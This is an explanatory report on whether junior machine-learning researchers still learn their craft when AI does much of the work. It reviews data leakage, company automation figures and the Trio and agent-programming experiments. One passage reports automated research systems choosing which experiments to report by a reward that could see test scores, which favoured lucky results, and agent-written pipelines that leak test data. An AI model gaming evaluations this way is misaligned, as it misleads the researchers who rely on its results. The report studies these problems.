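# How junior machine-learning researchers learn their craft when AI does part of the work

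## How junior researchers learn, and what AI help changes

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People enter ML research as doctoral students, interns or new engineers on a company's research team, and they learn most of the craft on the job by writing code, running experiments and finding out why the experiments fail. AI systems now do a large part of that work, and it is unclear whether newcomers who rely on them still learn to do it themselves. No randomized study of ML researchers' training seems to exist, so the evidence comes from students, professional programmers, operators of industrial plants and scientists in other fields.

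In the first year, a supervisor typically gives a newcomer a published paper to reproduce, which means rebuilding the method and checking whether it reaches the published score. At first it usually doesn't, because papers leave out details that matter. The newcomer writes a training loop, the code that feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss), adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Plotted against time, the loss should fall fairly smoothly. When the curve spikes or flattens too early, someone has to work out whether the cause is the step size, a corrupted batch of data or a bug. Once a new method works, the newcomer runs ablations, which are versions of the method with one component removed, to see which component produces the improvement.

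The team needs the results of this work, but the work also trains the person who does it, and supervisors often care more about the training. Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, imagines a professor who gives two new PhD students projects that the professor could finish in a month or two. The professor expects each student to take a year, and regards the project as "the vehicle" and the scientist as the deliverable. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes a similar arrangement at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a senior scientist asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results, and the junior develops judgment by doing so. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* points out that PhD programmes are one of the main ways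 in which a field reproduces itself, so the stakes are larger for a whole discipline. These accounts come from observers and insiders and aren't backed by data, though few working scientists would dispute them.

Until recently, a supervisor who wanted ablations had to have someone run them, and that person learned by doing it. An AI system can now run them by itself, so the supervisor can get the results without anyone being trained.

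### A leak between training and test data

Data leakage is a common fault that can lead researchers to false conclusions. Researchers train a model on one part of their data and score it on another part that it has not seen, the test set. A leak lets information about the test set into the training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. New data will not contain that relationship, so the score is too high. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex ML models far outperform logistic regression, an older statistical method, at predicting civil wars. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the advantage disappeared.

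Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe an analyst who has 1,000 gene measurements for each of 200 people and wants to predict who has cancer. Using all 200 people, the analyst picks the 20 genes that differ most between the sick and the healthy. The analyst then runs ten-fold cross-validation, which fits a model to nine tenths of the people, scores it on the remaining tenth, and repeats until everyone has been in the test portion once. The mistake, which is easy to miss, is that the people in each test portion have already helped to choose the genes.

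To estimate the damage in an extreme case, suppose that half the people have cancer and all 1,000 measurements are pure noise, so that no model can be expected to beat a coin toss on new people. The 20 chosen genes are then the most extreme 2% of 1,000 chance differences. Their z-scores (differences in units of standard error) lie beyond 2.33 in either direction and average about 2.7 in size. With 100 people in each group, that average corresponds to a gap of about 0.38 standard deviations. A rule that adds up 20 such genes with equal weight separates the groups by 0.38 × √20, or about 1.7 standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between the two bell curves classifies about 80% of people correctly. If the analyst instead repeats the gene selection inside each training portion, the score falls back to about 50%.

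Now take a student who has just obtained the 80%.

Working alone, the student first has to suspect the number. A good next step is to shuffle the cancer labels at random and rerun everything, including gene selection. A sound pipeline would now score 50%. This one still scores about 80%, so the high score comes from a fault in the pipeline rather than from the biology. The student then changes one step at a time until the score collapses, which happens when gene selection moves inside the loop. This might take a week, but the student learns that no step may use the labels before the split, gains a shuffle test that works on almost any project, and gets better at recognizing results that are too good to be true.

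The student may also never notice the leak. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields, and by May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Those papers date from before AI systems could write whole pipelines unattended, so the researchers had done the work largely by hand and still missed the leakage. Most were scientists applying ML to their own subjects rather than ML researchers, but the figures are a reason not to idealize the old way of learning.

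Suppose instead that the student pastes the code into a chat assistant (an AI that answers questions and supplies code on request but does not edit the user's files) and asks why the score is so high. The assistant explains the leak in seconds, and may well cover related ones, such as filling in missing values from the whole dataset, or having duplicate records or images of the same patient on both sides of the split. The student noticed the problem, but the assistant found the cause. The student will probably retain more if they predict the corrected score before rerunning the code, because that gives them practice that pasting in the fix does not.

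A coding agent, which edits files itself and may run the code over many steps without a human, can handle the whole problem. The student asks for a valid evaluation, and the agent moves the selection step, reruns the experiment and reports 50%. The project gets the correct answer sooner than by either other route, but the student may not even know there was a leak unless they read the change and ask about it. This is delegation, meaning that the AI produces the solution and the person uses it with little reasoning of their own.

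Agents also write code that leaks test data. *SemPipes* (2026), a paper on ML pipelines for tabular data, reports several agent-generated pipelines that join the training and test data before scaling them or filling in missing values. The paper connects this habit with code from Kaggle, a website for prediction contests where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a subtler problem in two open-source systems that carry out a research project from hypothesis to finished paper. Neither system used test data during training, but both chose which experiments to report using a reward that had access to test scores, and so favoured lucky results. Those systems are now old, but someone who has never met the problem would not know to ask whether newer ones share it.

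Better software could take some of this burden off people. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) notes that language models generate pipelines faster than any human can review them, and proposes tools that refuse to execute a leaking step. Such tools catch the leaks their rules cover, but recognising others requires knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it, a fault that takes some knowledge of medicine to spot.

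### How much of this work AI does in 2026

The best-known figures come from two companies that build and sell the systems, and all are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included, and junior researchers mostly write experimental code.

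The same document discusses most of the tasks of a junior researcher's first year. AI systems reproduced about 20% of the papers in a benchmark called CORE-Bench in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The benchmark supplies each paper's original code and data, which makes the task easier than rebuilding a method from its description. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, a task that Anthropic estimates would take a person two to three days. In a recurring test of making a small training program run faster, a Claude model achieved a speed-up of about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times.

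Anthropic tested its models' judgment by asking them for a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. With another Claude as the judge, its best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also says its own staff progress from carrying out tasks that somebody else has specified, to designing an approach to a goal, to deciding which problems deserve work. It says Claude is strongest at the first of these and weakest at the last. AI is therefore best at the work a company would normally give its newest people.

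OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and each intervention presumably depended on someone who could tell that the agent had gone wrong.

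Both documents measure output through lines of code, experiments, tasks completed or, in Anthropic's case, a staff poll on how much more people produce with AI. Neither measures what the staff can do without it.

### Output is not learning

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while AI help is available. Unassisted skill is what the person can do after that help is removed, including weeks later and on new problems. Skill formation is growth in unassisted skill over a period of study or work. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill, which is a worry for senior researchers, whereas the worry for juniors is that they never acquire the skill.

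Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, supplies a notation for this. The paper is a proposal for research, with a review of the existing trials, and it makes no claim that AI is eroding skills across the population. Its main quantities are:

- **Z**, the assigned form of help: an interface that delivers answers, one that gives hints, one that comments on the user's own attempt, and so on.
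- **A**, the actual division of mental work: who does the planning, the generating, the checking and the correcting.
- **Y**, the immediate output, such as working code or a finished essay.
- **K₀** and **K₁**, unassisted skill before and after a period of use, with ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Fan also distinguishes people who are using a skill they already have (state S) from people who are still forming one (state F). A person's state depends on the domain. An experienced engineer learning an unfamiliar programming library is in F for that library. This was the case in the experiment with the Trio library, where engineers with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. A junior ML researcher may be in S for writing Python and in F for reading loss curves.

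Separating Z from A matters because people do not always use a tool as its designers intended. One student may click through hints without thinking, while another may take a complete answer and test every line. Experimenters can assign Z at random, but the user chooses A. Of the trials that Fan reviews, three randomized Z and none randomized A, so if people who ask for explanations learn more, it may be because they would have learned more anyway. This self-selection affects much of the evidence on the subject.

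A rise in Y carries no information about ΔK because output depends on the person and the machine together. Loosely, Y = f(K, M, A), where M, which is not in Fan's notation, is the ability of the AI. When a company releases a better model, M goes up and Y goes up with it, even for a user whose K has not changed. ΔK depends on what the person practised. A rise in Y can therefore accompany a gain in skill, no change, or a loss, and the trials in Fan's review range from clear losses to clear gains in unassisted skill.

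Before capable AI, M was small and much the same for everyone, so Y was a rough guide to K. A student who handed in a working replication could usually replicate a paper. Grades, publications and hiring all rely on that inference, though it was never perfect. Psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Fan cites work by Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) showing that either can occur without the other.

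In the leak example, all three versions that end in a fix produce the same Y, a corrected evaluation that reports 50%, so a supervisor who sees only the report cannot tell them apart. Measuring K₁ would mean giving each student a new pipeline some weeks later, with a different leak (such as duplicate patients), and seeing who finds it without AI. Measuring ΔK would also require a similar test at the start, because a student who finds the second leak may have known about leaks all along.

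### Reasons to expect a loss

Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow the work down by making learners recall things, keep track of their own understanding and correct their own errors. Fan argues that if this effort is part of how skill forms, an assistant that does the effortful work by default also takes away the learning. Handing mental work to a tool is called cognitive offloading, and it does no harm when the learner would have learned nothing from the work. In the leak example, though, the shuffle test and the elimination of steps are work the researcher would learn from.

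Researchers learn more from errors than how to correct them. DeBardeleben argues that repeated contact with failed runs and imperfect data teaches them to recognize an odd result. Somebody who has watched forty ordinary loss curves, for example, notices when the next one is abnormal. On this view, junior researchers who delegate this work to AI would lack a sense of what normal looks like, and the gap would be hard to see until an abnormal result came along.

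Part of that sense is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by doing and that experts find hard to write down. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and give the example of a researcher who recognises that a curve has the wrong shape but cannot fully explain how. They add that journals seldom print failures, so knowledge of what does not work stays inside laboratories. They are writing about the training data of AI systems, using battery chemistry as their case, but if they are right, the point also applies to learners, since an assistant cannot explain to a student what nobody wrote down. The argument is probably weaker for ML, because an ML experiment leaves its code, settings and logs on a disk even when it fails, and a company can train models on them. Anthropic's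 crashed training jobs are at least one case where troubleshooting did not require a human's feel for the system.

The oldest argument concerns supervision. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic control leaves the human operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Operators need more skill to handle these unusual situations than to run the system normally. They develop that skill only through use and feedback, but automation takes away the chance to use it, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. The first generation of monitors copes by "riding on their skills" from running the plant by hand, which their successors will not have. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need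 the greatest investment in operator training.

ML research in 2026 fits this pattern quite well, because the senior people who direct agents learned before there were any. Ergosphere says its author's colleagues know what the code should do before they ask for it, whereas new students reach for the agent before the textbook. If the pattern holds, it affects who will be able to review AI-produced research in ten years. But Bainbridge reports no measurements of successive generations of operators, and the sentence about riding on skills records only "some concern". A plant operator may also have only seconds to act, whereas a researcher with a doubtful result can spend a day on it, rerun the code, or have a second AI system examine it.

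Her remedies also apply to ML research. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. For an ML group, the equivalent is one replication a year without an agent, which takes only a few weeks of a junior's time and some computing. DeBardeleben mentions a similar practice from aviation and nuclear control, "manual gates" at which staff do by hand what the system could do.

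### Reasons to expect a gain

Junior researchers working without AI spend a lot of time stuck. Their supervisor may be unavailable, the person who wrote the data loader may have left, or they may be embarrassed to ask the group a basic question. An AI assistant can explain the same thing at any hour, at whatever level the student asks for, and as many times as they need. Struggling with a problem helps students learn when they have some way to solve it. A student who has never heard that feature selection can leak information from the test set might search for a month and then wrongly blame the biology, so an explanation would help them more than further struggle.

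AI can also shorten the wait for feedback. Bainbridge held that people acquire knowledge by using it and getting feedback about whether it worked. If a failed run takes two days to diagnose, a student may complete six experiments in a month; if it takes an hour, the student may complete perhaps twenty and get more practice interpreting results. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, but it notes that its computing capacity has also grown a great deal, and the figure doesn't show who interpreted the results. The extra experiments train students only if they interpret the results themselves. Fan cites the doer effect, a finding from education research that active practice predicts learning better than passive study of the material. Designing experiments and interpreting their results counts as active practice, while reading an agent's summaries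 is closer to passive study.

Researchers learn nothing about ML from much of the friction in their work, such as mismatched software versions, full disks and unpredictable job schedulers. OpenAI's staff say that agents are particularly good at this kind of troubleshooting. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where teams used to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This mostly saves juniors time, but at office hours they could also watch an experienced colleague reason about a fault, which is one of the few ways people pass on tacit knowledge.

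Optimists assume that researchers can tell which difficulties teach them something, and can keep those while giving AI the rest. Ergosphere argues that they can't, because the boring and important parts of the work are tangled together, and a researcher may not learn for three years which afternoon of debugging taught something fundamental. That is probably too pessimistic about version conflicts and full disks, which anyone can recognise as chores. A bad loss curve is harder to judge, because it may come from a routine fault or from a real misunderstanding of the method, and the student finds out which only by tracing the cause.

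## The randomized experiment with the Trio library

The most direct test of what learners lose when an AI assistant does the work for them comes from software engineering. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar library, gave half of them an AI chat assistant, and then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower and finished the learning task only slightly sooner. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result runs against its commercial interest, although the assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from its competitor OpenAI.

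### What the programmers had to learn

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. An ordinary Python program does one thing at a time. If it requests three records from a server and each takes two seconds to arrive, it needs six seconds and is idle for nearly all of them. With Trio, the programmer starts the three requests together inside a block called a nursery, and all three records arrive after about two seconds. The nursery stays open until every task in it has ended, and if one task fails, the nursery raises the error.

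Beginners tend to make the same few mistakes. Some Trio functions can pause, and the programmer must write "await" in front of any call to one. Without it, Python creates a coroutine, an object that describes the work, but never runs it. The program continues, perhaps with a warning. The command that starts a task in a nursery needs the function itself, so a beginner who calls the function first passes in a coroutine and gets an error. The command also returns nothing, so the programmer has to provide a place, such as a dictionary, for tasks to store their results. Knowing what a coroutine is lets a programmer diagnose most of these mistakes quickly instead of guessing.

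Shen and Tamkin picked Trio because fewer people know it than asyncio, another Python library for the same purpose, and because its designers meant it to be easy to use. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Both came with starter code and a short explanation of the concepts, much like the exercises a company gives new engineers for an internal tool.

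Everyone began with a warm-up exercise in plain Python, without AI, and then had up to 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. The control group and the AI group, with 26 people each, both had the instructions and web search. The AI group could also ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task.

Participants took the quiz straight afterwards and could not use AI for it. It had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts. Some questions showed faulty code and asked what was wrong. Others asked what a piece of code would do, for example when each of several tasks would start and finish. The rest tested concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its children fails. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people who supervise AI-written code have to read it to verify it, debug it when it fails, and understand the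 library well enough to judge whether the code's design suits it. They left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

In Fan's notation, the quiz measures K₁, unassisted skill after a period of use. None of the participants had used Trio before, so K₀ was close to zero for that library, and the quiz score alone is a reasonable estimate of their gain in skill.

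### Four pilots

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots before the main experiment, and in the early ones they had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot, with 39 participants, 35% of the control group used it anyway, copying the instructions into an AI tool and pasting back the results. In the second, with 107 participants, about 25% still used it despite stricter warnings. Hidden use makes the two groups more alike. If a quarter of the control group had AI help, the measured gap would be about three quarters of the true one. Other online experiments that rely on participants' promises probably have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed that the control group followed the rules.

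In the third pilot, with 20 participants, people scrolled between quiz questions and used the code in some to work out the answers to others, so the researchers spread the quiz over several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because faster AI users had been getting through more tasks and so had seen more of the concepts before the quiz.

The fourth pilot, again with 20 people, revealed a different problem. The control group got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text and catching errors, and only 60% finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. The AI group was much faster (d = 1.11) and scored much lower on the quiz (d = 1.7). For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin added hints on this syntax. They also planned for an effect half as large, because small pilots tend to overestimate effects.

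The researchers registered the plan and the marking scheme in advance and invited 58 crowd workers, of whom 53 finished. They excluded one who had left four questions blank after misjudging the quiz's length.

### Scores, times and errors

The control group scored 4.15 points more than the AI group on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen member of the control group would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only 52 participants, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. Adjusting for how long people took on the warm-up hardly changes the estimate (d = 0.725).

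The paper and most of the coverage put the loss at 17%, but 15% is the safer figure because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. A gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. Anthropic's own summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives averages of 50% and 67%, which would mean a gap of about 4.6 points, but its chart shows the control group at about 65%, which fits the 4.15. The 17% doesn't work as a relative drop either, since 4.15 points is about 23% of the control group's average. Shen and Tamkin list no change to the 17% in the second version of the paper (1 February 2026), only corrected typos in the table of participants and a corrected link.

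The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). This is weak evidence that AI saves no time. Four members of the control group did not finish the second task within the 35 minutes, whereas everyone with AI did, so the averages probably understate how long the control group needed. Participants with AI spent much of the time it could have saved them on talking to it. Some sent as many as 15 queries, and at least one spent a total of 11 minutes writing them.

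Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap in scores to the errors people ran into. The median was three errors in the control group and one among AI users. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant. Most errors in both groups were typing slips, but the control group also made many more errors specific to Trio, such as forgetting to await a coroutine, and the quiz tested the same ideas. The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. This fits the explanation, because both groups had code to read but the control group had more to repair. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown and did not randomly assign the number of errors.

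*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a blog post published about two weeks after the paper, raises a good objection. The AI users who kept sending their errors to the assistant spent the longest on the tasks and got the lowest scores of all, which should not happen if people learn by spending time and encountering errors. But Shen and Tamkin's claim is about errors people resolve themselves, and these users had the assistant resolve theirs. Other AI users, who asked only conceptual questions, encountered many errors, fixed them alone, and scored about as well as the control group.

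The participants seem to have been partly aware of what they had missed. The AI group rated the Trio tasks as easier than the control group did and rated their own learning lower. One participant wrote that they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another wanted to understand the library better but held back because of the time limit.

### Six ways of using the assistant

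Of the 25 people in the AI group whose recordings were available, 21 asked the AI for at least one explanation, and the other four asked only for code. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted these users into six patterns, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how long they spent actively coding.

| Pattern | What the users did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
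|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked follow-up questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
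| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or repair the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the three engaged patterns averaged (2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65) / 12, or about 69%. The 12 in the three reliant patterns averaged about 33%. The control group averaged about 65%, so having the assistant does not appear to have lowered the engaged users' scores. The engaged users were also no slower than the reliant users. They took about 23 minutes on average and the reliant users about 24, because the slow iterative debuggers raised the reliant average.

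The experiment doesn't show that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations, because participants chose how to use it. Suppose the assistant lowers every user's score by 15 percentage points, however they use it, and the people who ask for explanations would have scored best anyway. The standard deviation of the scores is about 21 percentage points (4.15 divided by 0.738, as a share of 27). On a bell curve around 65%, the better half of the group would average about 82% without AI and the weaker half about 49%. Subtracting 15 points from each gives 67% and 34%, close to the 69% and 33% in the experiment.

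Alternatively, suppose that only the manner of use matters. The engaged users then lose nothing and the reliant users lose about 32 points, which again gives the observed averages. The difference matters to a supervisor because telling a student to ask for explanations protects the student under the second account but makes no difference under the first.

The first account is deliberately extreme, since people don't sort themselves so neatly by ability. There is also slight evidence in the data that how people use the AI matters. People in the progressive pattern asked questions during the first task and handed the second to the AI, and they did badly on the quiz largely because they had mastered none of the second task's concepts. Differences in ability can't explain this, because the comparison is between two tasks done by the same people. Tiredness or loss of interest might explain it,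 and the group had only four people.

All six groups in the table are small, and the 86% comes from two people. Shen and Tamkin also labelled the patterns high- or low-scoring after seeing the scores, which would produce some gap between such small groups even if the patterns had no effect. Users who used more of their queries for debugging scored lower (r = −0.41, p = 0.043), but people who are already struggling have more reason to send such queries. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis of patterns does not show a causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of programming contests that relies on the experiment for causal support, treats the average effect as causal and the contrast between patterns as descriptive.

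### How far the result reaches

The participants were not beginners at programming. In the paper's table, 29 of the 52 reported seven or more years of coding, 19 reported four to six, and only four reported one to three. (In the first version of the paper, the counts for the two groups add up to 27 and 25, apparently because two entries are swapped, but this does not affect the total of 29.) In addition, 38 participants had already used asyncio. Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", and InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a news report for software developers, at one point calls them "52 junior engineers". The table suggests they were more experienced than that, though some may well have held junior jobs, since years of coding can include school and hobbies and most participants were between 25 and 35.

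The experiment therefore shows what happens when fairly experienced programmers learn one new tool. In the blog post *Opinionated Read*, Graham Lee interprets the paper's chart as showing that the least experienced programmers became much faster with AI without learning less. That group has four people, two with AI and two without, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. The control group also started with a small advantage. Six of its members had perfect scores on a short test of asynchronous concepts before the experiment, compared with three in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin report no adjustment for this.

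Participants spent at most 35 minutes with Trio and took the quiz straight away. Lee argues that this measures recall rather than skill, and asks what a test after four hours, a day or a week would have shown. The gap between the groups might grow, since harder practice often helps more after a delay, or it might vanish as both groups forget a library they have no further reason to use. Shen and Tamkin list the short period as a limitation and say that studies should follow people for months or years. Results from other studies are also more mixed. Fan's review includes both this experiment and a supervised trial with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

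The payment and the instructions probably made the loss larger. Participants received a flat 150 dollars, and the researchers told them to finish as fast as they could. They knew a quiz would follow, but a good score earned them nothing. Those terms made it tempting to let the assistant write the code, and an engineer who expected to maintain that code for a year would have more reason to study it. A doctoral student two days before a conference deadline, however, is in much the same position as these participants.

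*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* goes further than the other critiques and concludes that the experiment can't show whether AI impairs learning. Its main reason is that the control group worked in a browser-based editor for job interviews, apparently without code completion or other modern aids, while the AI group had an assistant that supplied the missing syntax. On this view, the experiment compared working with tools to working without them, and put the control group under more stress.

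The criticism is fair when applied to the comparison of times. It is less convincing about the quiz, because worse tools and more stress should have lowered the control group's scores, yet that group scored higher. Its lead was even larger in the fourth pilot, where syntax trouble was worst, although 20 people is too few to support a firm conclusion. The criticism is right that the experiment compared a chat assistant with a bare editor. A comparison with the tools programmers used before AI might produce a smaller gap, if part of the control group's advantage came from having to write out every line.

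The same post finds the effect too large to believe because a loss of this size would be obvious in everyday life. But the loss is in knowledge of one library, minutes after people first used it. Nobody would notice that at work, where a programmer who has forgotten how a nursery handles errors looks it up. InfoQ quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who makes a similar point that the experiment measures how people learn unfamiliar things, not their general programming ability.

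Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. About half of the AI users retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He says that the AI users were 25% faster if those who spent most of their time retyping are excluded. This figure helps estimate how fast people could work with AI, but it excludes people based on how they chose to work, so the remaining AI users are no longer comparable with the control group. Retyping did not help people learn, as the retypers scored about the same as those who pasted.

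Goedecke also argues that faster work gives people more to learn from. A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task learns more overall if they complete more than 1.33 tasks in the time one would take without AI. In this experiment, the AI group's average time implies only about 1.09. A coding agent could raise that number considerably, but it would probably also lower the 75%. A second task also teaches less than the first if it covers the same material. Goedecke adds that GPT-4o was already an old model when the experiment took place. A better model could have improved the code very little, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, but it might have reduced the 31 minutes that the iterative debuggers took.

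The programme of ICLR 2026, a large ML conference, lists the paper. Shen and Tamkin do not seem to have replied publicly to the critics, but their list of limitations covers several of the same points, including the single task, the weak incentive to learn and the lack of a measure of participants' skill at prompting an AI. Lee's complaint that others could not repeat the experiment exactly still stands, because the paper does not include the name of the interview platform, the assistant's full instructions or the whole quiz.

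For ML researchers, the result probably applies best to learning a new software framework, which newcomers do often. It is weaker evidence about learning to run experiments. Many of the control group's mistakes produced an error message, and they could keep changing the code until the message went away. A leak between training and test data produces no message, and researchers who work by hand often miss it too. The advantage of working without AI could be smaller for such faults, or larger if the habit of asking why code behaves oddly transfers to them.

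### Whether coding agents would do more harm

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did. A chat user has to read the task, decide what to ask and put the answer into the file, and several participants reread the instructions while writing a query. An agent removes most of those steps. Shen and Tamkin therefore describe their setting as a lower bound on cognitive offloading. In a footnote to its summary of the study, Anthropic predicts that products such as Claude Code, its own agent, will have a more pronounced effect on skills.

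The prediction is plausible, because the people who delegated everything were the closest in the experiment to agent users, and they averaged 39%. But people who offload more work don't necessarily lose more skill, and some of the findings point the other way. The delegators did the least work and still scored higher than the iterative debuggers, who worked the longest. Pasting code did no more harm than typing it out. The two people with the best scores also let the AI write the code, then asked it questions about what it had written. Agent users can do the same and have more time for it. It is unclear how many would, since only two of the 26 did so here, even with a quiz coming. The experiment did not include an agent, so testing the prediction requires a trial that gives people agents and then tests them without any AI.

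## Other experiments with programming and data-science tasks

A July 2026 experiment comes close to testing Shen and Tamkin's prediction about agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a small web game, half with a coding agent and half with a chatbot that helped only with syntax. The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but then did clearly worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80).

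### A web game built with an agent

The game was a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and whoever fills a whole row or column wins. The students had up to 50 minutes to write it in three files, one each for the page structure (HTML), the styling (CSS) and the game logic (JavaScript). Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 students from two American colleges, of whom 11 were doctoral students, 31 were master's students and 17 were undergraduates. They excluded five from the analysis for failing attention checks. The students had been coding for a little over five years on average. Nobody told the students that questions about the code would follow, whereas the programmers in the Trio experiment knew a quiz was coming.

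The agent was Aider, an open-source program that edits the user's files, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each edit, it showed the changed lines and a short summary, and the student accepted or rejected the edit. The chatbot ran on the same model but could not see the student's code, and it gave only a few lines of generic example code at a time. Balepur and colleagues compared the agent with a chatbot rather than with a control group without AI because people in such control groups often use AI anyway, which spoiled Shen and Tamkin's first pilots. The experiment therefore cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

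After the first task, a language model wrote each student up to 12 questions about their own files. The students answered without seeing their code, except for any snippet included in the question.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements occur in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
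| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The averages come to roughly 67% for the agent users and 84% for the chatbot users. The largest gap is on the question type that measures understanding least. Both snippets do the same thing, so a student could understand the program perfectly and still not remember which version is in it. Guessing would score 50%, and the agent users scored barely above that, while the chatbot users recognised lines they had typed themselves. Without this question type, the overall gap shrinks from about 17 points to about 11.

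Of the four kinds of question, predicting the effect of a change is probably the closest to what debugging requires, and there the groups tied. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that the agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code. Both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong, so the first explanation seems unlikely. The gap on questions about a function's purpose is harder to dismiss, because people who can't say what a function in their own program is for will have trouble checking it.

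Most students put little effort into using the agent. About 79% of their 152 prompts copied the task's requirements. Students who at some point put a requirement into technical terms, for instance by naming the page element that should hold a message, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who pasted requirements. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group. These categories overlap, since 25 of the 27 agent users pasted at least once. Those seven also had the highest scores on a web-skills quiz that everyone took beforehand, so the differences in comprehension may be due more to prior skill than to how students used the agent.

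Asking for explanations did not seem to help. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below those who pasted. In the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations did best. Six students are too few to overturn that result, but it came from groups about as small, so the advice to ask for explanations remains unproven.

### Extending the game without the agent

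The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning (occupying all four corners), colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Both groups now had the syntax chatbot but not the agent, so they still had some AI help. Only 16% had expected to have to extend their code.

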